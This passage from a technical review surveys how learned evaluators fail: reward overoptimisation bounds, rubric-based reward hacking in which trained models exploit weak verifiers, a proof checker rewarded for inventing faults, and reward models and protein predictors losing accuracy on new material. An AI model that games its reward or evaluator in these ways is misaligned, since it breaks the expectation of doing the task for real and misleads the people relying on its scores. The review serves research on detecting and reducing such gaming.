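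### Measuring the decline

Measuring how responses change during a search takes many judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then searched for responses with high proxy scores, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. The gold scores rose and then fell, while the proxy scores kept rising.

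They measured the amount of search by *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the optimised generator writes. Here π(y) is the probability that this generator writes y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model does. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. If d is its square root, the gold scores closely followed

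best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By the first formula, all the benefit of searching has gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. By the second, this happens at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

The gold score peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more data, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the search, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy's scores cannot explain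 why the gold score fell, because with such errors it would have kept rising. The researchers attribute the proxies' failures mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation. Its gold standard was itself a learned evaluator, so the experiment could not show what happens when a search exploits differences between a reward model and the people it is meant to represent.

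### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain from optimisation is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain is the expected true quality of the chosen response minus the average. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of true quality across responses. K is the largest KL divergence the generator may reach, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The model has a fixed stock of possible responses, whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, and p is the share of them that suit a given prompt.

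The proof has two parts, one for each limit. The first concerns K. If the generator chose without regard to quality, the quality of its choice would have the average value and a standard deviation of at most σ. A general inequality limits how much a change of distribution can raise an average. For every positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

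The second part concerns M, the number of comparisons. These involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the expected quality of the others is the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each could do no better than choose the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normally distributed qualities is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the average.

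Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of the same order is achievable. One way is to rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For large K and M, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy comparisons don't change the order of growth.

More data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2M) is 13.3 and the data limit is 5.16σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the logarithm rises to 15.6 and the limit to 5.59σ, only about 8% higher. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, ten times the data raises K by only 2.3, which for best-of-N selection means multiplying N by about ten.

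In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N selection reached at any N. For the smallest proxies, trained on noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M, 80.3% for one based on √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

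The gains clearly grow more slowly than √M, but the results for the smallest proxies don't show whether the gains follow √(ln M) or ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted those proxies slightly better. For the two larger proxy sizes, √(ln M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N selection with an idealised form of KL-penalised training. They did not test human preferences or actual reinforcement learning.

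The experiment supports the shape of the law more than its exact numbers. The search stopped at N = 8,192, where the KL divergence is 8.0. With p = 1, K would then be the tighter limit for any M above about 1,500, but the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, a, so the 8% applies to the theoretical limit, not the measured gains.

The theory also assumes that comparing some responses gives no information about the quality of any others. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalise to judge the responses. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. But an evaluator that had learned a simple and correct rule could judge responses that were never compared, and the proven limit on gain would not apply to it.

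### What a limit on search can guarantee

A KL limit restricts how far the generator moves on average, so the generator can still exploit rare errors in the evaluator. Suppose a language model writes a certain bad response once in a million attempts, and the evaluator gives that response the top score. A new generator that writes it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, has a KL divergence of 1.06 from the original. Best-of-7 selection has a slightly higher divergence, 1.09, but returns the bad response at most seven times in a million.

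In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) base their guarantees on *coverage* instead. Their coverage coefficient, C, compares an ideal generator with the base model that produces the responses. C is the ratio of a response's probability under the ideal generator to its probability under the base model, averaged over the ideal generator's responses. A low C means the base model produces good responses fairly often.

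Let ε now be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, with true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected quality of best-of-N selection falls short of the ideal generator's by at most

C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because best-of-N selection can make any response up to N times as common as under the base model. The mean squared error on the selected responses can therefore be up to N times as large, and the average error can be as high as ε√N.

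With ε = 0.01 and C = 16, the bound is lowest at N ≈ 600, where its two terms are about 0.12 and 0.25. At N = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also show that, for any N, there are problems on which best-of-N selection loses about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. A developer may not know the N at which the decline will start, and it may differ for each prompt.

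Best-of-N selection has a better guarantee if the ratio of the ideal generator's probability to the base model's is at most C for every response, not just on average. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly once in 16 attempts, and the ideal generator picks at random from those correct answers. The ratio is then 16 for every correct answer, and with N at about 74 the shortfall is only about 0.09.

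The same paper describes a more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism. It picks a response at random, with probability proportional to how far the response's score exceeds a cut-off, so an enormous score gives only a limited advantage. For a suitable setting, the shortfall is at most of order ε√C, or 0.04 in the example with C = 16, and this guarantee does not get worse as N grows. No method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

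This method in effect replaces the KL penalty with one based on ½(C − 1), where C is now computed for the generator being penalised. In the bad-response example, the generator that writes that response 10% of the time would have a penalty of about 5,000, compared with at most 3 for best-of-7 selection. Huang and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can fail to give the same guarantee, however strong it is. The ensembles and novelty penalties discussed earlier are other ways to be cautious about high scores.

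In tests with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192, the cautious method's advantage over best-of-N selection depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N selection lowered accuracy on school arithmetic by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N selection raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N selection did well because answers in these tests were either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference when the quality of a whole proof matters.

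Coverage helps little when the goal is to find ideas that the base model would almost never produce. C is then enormous, and in the worst case no method can reliably find those ideas with an imperfect evaluator. Restricting the search to responses the base model often writes is safer, but it excludes many of the ideas the search was meant to find.

### When the search has no limit

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that understands its environment perfectly and brings about whatever outcome a fixed evaluator scores highest. They ask how much information about people's true preferences the evaluator must contain for the result to be acceptable. In their model, the number of bits is at least

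(1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The number u is roughly the value the agent would achieve by maximising a score unrelated to people's preferences. The number a is the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments. The bound divides by a because the designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the evaluator must identify acceptable outcomes for many different circumstances.

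If a is one in a million, v is ½ and u is 1/1000, the evaluator needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so training would take at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far larger. They suggest that for an agent maintaining a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the evaluator might have to identify millions or billions of acceptable outcomes.

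The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the rest. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that such grouping would not reduce the requirement much. Someone who thinks good outcomes follow a simple rule would reject the independence assumption, because a short description could then cover all of them. The theorem shows precisely what follows if the rule is complicated, but it doesn't establish that human preferences are that complicated.

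In the situations the paper covers, an agent that acts at random does little harm, because producing an extreme outcome takes skill. The paper also proves that, however few bits the designers can provide, limited search with some evaluator and some strength of KL penalty does better than acting without information. The theorem does not show how to find that evaluator or penalty strength. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the evaluator as the agent acts, a form of the online correction discussed earlier.

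### Gaming a rubric

Developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model, the *verifier*, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the evaluator's judgements easier to inspect and lets researchers see which ones a generator exploits.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of each.

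The researchers then took the criteria that the verifier marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical test, HealthBench, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

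Training made responses that exploited the verifier's existing weaknesses more common, but did not uncover new kinds of error. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size: the verifier had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors.

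A better verifier does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. The panel's three judges compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

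The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and have not yet tested whether rebalancing the rubrics would help. They also ran each training set-up only once, and their panel consists of language models, which may share some of the verifiers' weaknesses. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agreed with each other.

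They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being given it. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the verifier's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

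Later work tries to make such failures easier to study. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in the verifier and watch how the generator exploits them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a way to reduce the problem and compares the training verifier with a stronger judge every 20 steps. It also tracks the reward on familiar prompts, because a remedy that only slowed training would also appear to reduce gaming.

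## How well do judges of answers and proofs hold up on new material?

An evaluator can lose accuracy because the candidates it judges have changed, even when nobody is searching for its errors. If it scores 80% on its own test and 60% on another, part of the gap may be because the second test is harder, so the fairest comparison is with an evaluator of the same kind trained on the new material.

### Preferences from other sources

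Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the figures for such a comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model separately on three sets of helpfulness judgements and tested each resulting reward model on all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher, so guessing would give 50%.

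| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3 test data. But even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6% on that test, so about 12 of the 18 points come from the change of source and the rest from a harder or noisier test. Across the whole table, models trained on a different source from the test scored 4 to 12 points lower than the model trained on the same source.

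A model can score higher on a collection it was not trained on than the model trained on that collection. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about harmful responses, models trained on two other collections scored 92.6% and 96.5%, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. That model transferred poorly to Anthropic Harmless, where it scored 64.9%, compared with 72.5% for the model trained on Anthropic Harmless.

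These datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People supplied the preferences in both, while GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback. The correct labels may therefore change along with the responses, and Le and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

*Weak-to-strong* training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Averaged over 24 transfers from one collection to another, large models trained this way scored 6.4 points below models trained directly on the target collection. Models trained on true labels from a collection other than the target scored 5.2 points below that same baseline, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points of the gap. An ordinary held-out test from the training collection would have missed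 most of the problem. For example, one large model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that collection and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one collection replaces general features learned in pretraining with features specific to that collection. When they penalised changes to the model's internal features, the average shortfall fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. This is consistent with their explanation, but most of the shortfall remained, and in one transfer the large model still did worse than the small model used to train it.

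### What a reward model memorises

A reward model can pick up facts about how its training data was produced. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two collections of preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models. In the other, Community, a single language model wrote every response. For each collection, they trained a small reward model 25 times, leaving out a different group of people each time. They compared how well the models judged each pair of responses with and without that pair in their training data. A large difference means the models had to memorise the pair.

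In PRISM, the identity of the language models that wrote the two responses was among the best predictors of memorisation. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from language models that people usually preferred. When a less popular language model had written the better response, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. This shortcut works fairly well within PRISM, but an evaluator that relies on it could easily misjudge responses from a language model released later.

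In Community, the reward models did worse on unseen judgements by people with no more than a secondary education. These people differed from the others in when they were recruited, nearly all of them in a second wave, but not in their command of English or choice of topics.

On unseen pairs from either collection, the reward models also relied heavily on simple cues. They tended to favour responses that were longer or did what the user asked, and they had to memorise exceptions, such as a refusal that the user preferred.

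These findings are associations, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether the scores changed. They trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one, so their models probably memorised more than a carefully trained model would. The held-out people came from the same collections as everyone else, so the study identifies likely causes of failure under distribution shift but does not measure how large that failure would be.

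### New generators and new tasks

A new generator is one of the most common kinds of shift for an evaluator of model-written text. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, on the output of four standard mathematical models and three reasoning models, which explore at length, with doubts and second attempts, before answering. At each step the generator wrote five continuations, and the system kept the one the reward model scored highest.

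Using the evaluator to choose continuations raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of standard model and test. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the standard models' average rose from 46% to 56%. With the reasoning models, accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations, and the MATH-500 average fell from 67% to 64%. Picking continuations at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so a real decline means that the evaluator tended to choose worse steps, but several of the declines are small enough to be chance. In the ninth combination, a reasoning model rose from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad problems, the biggest gain in the study.

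Dontsov and colleagues looked for a cause by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the evaluator's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. From the 32,768 features in a middle layer, they selected 50 that responded much more strongly to the reasoning models' text than to the standard models' text. Forty of the 50 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and the other ten responded to mathematical content.

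The 80% figure describes features chosen because they distinguish two kinds of text, which do differ in format, so it does not mean that formatting determines 80% of the score. In a second, more suggestive test, a simple formula could predict much of the final score for reasoning models' text from the evaluator's second layer onwards, before much processing had taken place. For standard text, such predictions became accurate only in the later layers. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the evaluator was matching surface patterns. They studied only one process reward model and did not test whether retraining it on reasoning models' text would solve the problem.

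Wider training data did help in another setting. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an evaluator that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored about 0.86 on agents from its training data. It averaged 0.795 on attempts by an unfamiliar language model after training on one other model's attempts, and 0.835 after training on two. The tasks were the same, so the improvement came from the variety of models.

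On benchmarks missing from its training data, however, the evaluator did no better than the same network without that training, no matter how many other benchmarks it had trained on. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) reports a similar result for evaluators of agents that use software tools. Many process reward models trained on mathematics or web navigation struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, while evaluators trained on tool use did substantially better.

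### Harder problems than in training

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether an evaluator can find the first faulty step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its four parts, from easiest to hardest, are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, and two sets of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. One of the evaluators tested was trained on PRM800K, in which people labelled the steps of solutions to MATH problems. The table compares it with three others, using figures collected in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so an evaluator that accepts every solution gets zero.

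| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The evaluator trained on PRM800K lost 18 points between MATH and Omni-MATH, and some of that loss comes from the difficulty of the problems rather than their unfamiliarity. The evaluator did better on GSM8K, which was also outside its training data, than on MATH. The two general language models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, also lost 10 and 6.5 points between MATH and Omni-MATH, although nobody had trained them specifically to judge solutions to MATH problems.

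Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions that the PRM800K evaluator accepted fell from 95.3% to 86.3%. The share of faulty solutions in which it located the first mistake fell much further, from 53.1% to 29.8%.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an even harder test, made up of 200 solutions by three leading language models to recent olympiad problems. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger relative of the second evaluator in the table, scored 78.3 at finding the first faulty step on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The weaker evaluators marked nearly every step as correct.

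Some of this fall may occur because the correct labels differ between training and testing. Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification, even if its claim was true. Process reward models often learn a looser standard, whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, and an evaluator that applied this standard perfectly would still fail many of these tests.

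Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, suggests another reason why judges accept too much. A failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake. If it goes wrong at the eighth step, it supplies seven "correct" labels before its first "incorrect" one. A model trained on such data can keep its training error low by leaning towards acceptance and rewarding steps that merely sound plausible.

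Other results are favourable. When judging whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions) of 89.7%. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a process reward model trained only on MATH problems. It outperformed a competing model of the same size on both olympiad collections, despite starting from an older language model.

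An evaluator that has lost accuracy can still be useful. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which process reward models trained on easy problems helped choose answers to harder ones. Weighting each answer's votes by the evaluator's scores improved results by 8 to 10% over a simple majority vote.

### Model graders and expert graders

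Many graders of proofs are general language models that receive a marking scheme but no special training. No one can say how far a given proof is from their training data, because the data are too broad or too secret. Researchers can still compare the models' grades with experts' grades on new proofs.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such comparison here. Five language models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems, reworded to make memorised solutions less useful. A team of 48 experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven language models graded them too. Four of the seven were clearly too generous, with average scores above the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

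Llama 4 Maverick failed 9.8% of proofs, while the experts failed 32.3%. Even if the experts also failed every proof that the model failed, the model must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed. Passing a bad proof is a soundness error, the kind that a search for high scores would exploit.

In other settings, model judges err by being too harsh. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a language model's grading with that of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to omit. On the last part of a problem,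 which depended most on earlier parts, the model agreed with the graduates only 33% of the time, while the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time.

Experts also disagree about proofs, because whether a missing step should fail a proof depends on its intended readers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and large disagreements count for more. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

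Ospanov and colleagues planted the errors in these solutions, so the results may not carry over to the mistakes that models make on their own. They also found that when a model first argued for each possible grade and then judged the arguments, its agreement with the experts was 26% higher than with the best earlier method. This required no retraining.

Agreement on averages can hide disagreement about single proofs. A grader that wrongly passes ten proofs and wrongly fails ten others still gets the average right. In *GTBench* (2026), which tests graduate-level graph theory, a model grader gave GPT-5's proofs 82% and human experts gave them 81%. GPT-5 was the only generator whose two scores were this close. On some topics, the grader and the experts also gave different reasons for failing a proof.

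### Verifiers in a gold-medal system

The strongest evidence for learned proof checkers comes from systems built around them. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2's checker and generator in alternation. The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human entrant scored 90.

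These scores reflect the generator as well as the checker. In the final search, a single model generated and checked the proofs. If most of the candidate proofs were correct, even a poor checker would usually have picked a correct one.

Shao and colleagues found that when the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Training in verification therefore added an ability that the generator lacked. In the three contests with expert grading, the proofs for the 20 problems that the system fully solved passed all 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging about soundness errors, although four problems are a very small sample.

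Some of the paper's other gains are weaker evidence because the system's own checker measured them. If the checker and the generator shared a blind spot, those scores would rise even without real improvement.

A checker can also score proofs correctly and still be untrustworthy. Shao and colleagues noticed that a checker could earn full reward in training by giving a faulty proof the right low score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to review the checker's criticisms. By that second model's ratings, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

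The same review reduced the human labelling needed for new proofs. The system examined each new proof many times and gave it a low score only if the review upheld enough of the criticisms. If it upheld none, the proof counted as correct, and the developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The checker's success is therefore evidence that repeated retraining on the current generator's proofs works, but it is weaker evidence about how an evaluator performs when its developers leave it unchanged. The contest problems were also of the same general kind as the checker's training problems, which came from olympiads and similar competitions.

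### Exact proof checkers

The proof assistant Lean applies fixed logical rules to a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows. Its verdicts do not depend on training examples, so it is as reliable on a new kind of proof as on a textbook exercise. A generator can make any number of attempts without getting an invalid proof accepted, unless it finds a bug in the small core program that does the checking.

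A rejection by Lean is less informative than an acceptance, because the idea behind a proof may be sound even though the formal version lacks a detail. Most mathematicians also write in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check, so a person or model must first translate the argument. Gonzalez and colleagues give the effort this takes as one reason collections of formal proofs remain small. Learned graders can read ordinary proofs directly, but they make the errors described above.

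Lean also cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. A result from January 2026 shows how this can matter. Two AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, produced a Lean proof that settled a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which

a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!

where a and b are each at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. Taken literally, this is trivial. If a equals n, both expressions become n!·b!, so the first always divides the second, and the other conditions hold for any large n with b = n. Erdős presumably did not intend that answer. The version that the systems proved also requires a and b to be smaller than n by a fixed proportion, which rules it out.

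Lean would accept a correct proof of either version. Choosing between them requires knowing the subject and the purpose of the question. The definitions also need checking, because formal languages have conventions that can surprise a reader. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Formalisation still leaves people with much less work. They have to check the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, but not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. If developers give this work to a learned evaluator, its errors on unfamiliar statements matter again. An exact checker also does not assess whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

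## How well do predictors of scientific results hold up on new material?

Experiments can show whether a prediction about a protein or a material was right, so they test learned evaluators more clearly than human preferences or informal proofs do. In these tests, evaluators often still work on candidates somewhat outside their training data. How far outside depends on what is new about the candidate, and one that looks very unfamiliar may be easier to judge than one that differs in a single important respect.

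### Protein designs far from the training data

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) used several models to design new variants of GB1, a 56-amino-acid protein that binds to antibodies, then made and tested them. *Nature Communications* later published the study as Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024). The training data contained the binding strength of nearly all GB1 variants with one or two mutations.

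The simplest model, linear regression, adds up a separate effect for each mutation. A fully connected network can also learn how mutations affect one another. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors all along the sequence, and a graph convolutional network applies them to amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. The researchers also combined 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting values. One version used the median prediction, and a more cautious version used the 5th percentile, a score that 95% of the networks exceeded.

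They then searched for sequences with high predicted scores at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations from natural GB1. They chose 41 designs for each model at each distance, for a total of 1,968 proteins. They produced the proteins in yeast cells and measured whether each one appeared on the cell surface, which suggests that it had folded, and whether it bound to an antibody.

Every model could design working proteins with five or ten mutations, and nearly all such designs from linear regression and the fully connected network bound more strongly than natural GB1. Most designs with more than ten mutations did not bind at all. The researchers retested five of the best designs with 20 mutations individually, and all of them bound less well than the natural protein.

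The convolutional networks, and especially the graph network, failed in a different way. Many of their designs still folded with as many as 50 mutations, which left only about a tenth of the original sequence, but they did not bind. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that this happened because most mutations that stop GB1 from binding do so by unfolding it. The binding data therefore mostly reflected folding, and a network could fit them well by learning what keeps a protein folded.

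The 100 convolutional networks made similar predictions for variants with up to two mutations, but their predictions diverged increasingly as more mutations were added, which is a clear case of underspecification. At ten mutations, single networks produced few strong binders, while the ensembles did about as well as linear regression. The cautious ensemble did best overall because it also designed a few working proteins with 20 mutations.

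Choosing a model by an ordinary test would have led to the wrong choice for design. The graph network was best at finding the 100 best of 121,174 variants with four mutations, but it was worse than the simpler models at designing proteins with five or ten mutations. The test variants were mutated at only four sites, which are known for strong interactions between their mutations, while the designs could change any site.

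### When mutations interact

Linear regression works far from its training data only if the effects of mutations roughly add up, which they often do. Gelman and colleagues trained models on single mutations and tested them on combinations. Most of the models, including linear regression, ranked the combinations well, with average correlations above 0.75.

In *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case by putting about 15,000 variants of rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, into bacteria whose growth depended on it. They compared the bacteria's growth with the predictions of three models trained on related natural sequences. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.45 for single mutations. They were negative for combinations of mutations, so bacteria with higher-scoring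 combinations tended to grow worse.

Much of the problem came from two mutations at a single site, which the models had favoured but which were harmful in every combination. Excluding the variants with these mutations raised one model's correlation from −0.30 to +0.24. The researchers had used two of the three models to choose which mutations to combine, so the selection of overestimates described earlier probably made the results worse.

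They next trained ProteinNPT, a neural network for predicting protein function, on all their measurements. From 200 variants that it scored highly, they chose 11 with 6 to 12 mutations each. Eight of these did not support bacterial growth, and two supported better growth than the starting enzyme did. Yet the same kind of network had predicted the fitness of the original combinations well after training only on single mutations.

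Simply combining mutations that had worked before did no worse. Of six such designs, three did not support growth and two improved it, including the one with the best growth in the study. Adding to that design one more mutation that was beneficial by itself severely impaired growth. Few designs were tested, but this shows that a single interaction between mutations can ruin a promising design.

Newer and larger models also lose accuracy on combinations of mutations. *ProTEUS* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed partly by a biotechnology company and trained on 182 sets of protein measurements. Its ranking correlation was 0.933 on new variants from the same sets, but averaged 0.448 when the researchers trained it on variants with few mutations and tested it on variants of the same protein with more. MULTI-evolve, an earlier method, averaged 0.295 on the same test.

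MULTI-evolve may be an easy baseline to beat. *Complex claims require simple baselines* (Brüne, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which MULTI-evolve's predictions for combinations of mutations amounted to adding up their separate effects, although its developers presented it as able to learn how mutations interact. *FLIP2*, a set of tests based on seven new protein datasets, also found that simpler models often matched or beat large protein language models fine-tuned on the same data.

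Better training data can help more than a better model. In *Machine Learning-Driven Simulations of the SARS-CoV‑2 Fitness Landscape*, models trained on about 100,000 combinations of mutations made accurate predictions for omicron strains, which have many more mutations than the training variants. Models trained on smaller datasets of mostly single mutations did much worse.

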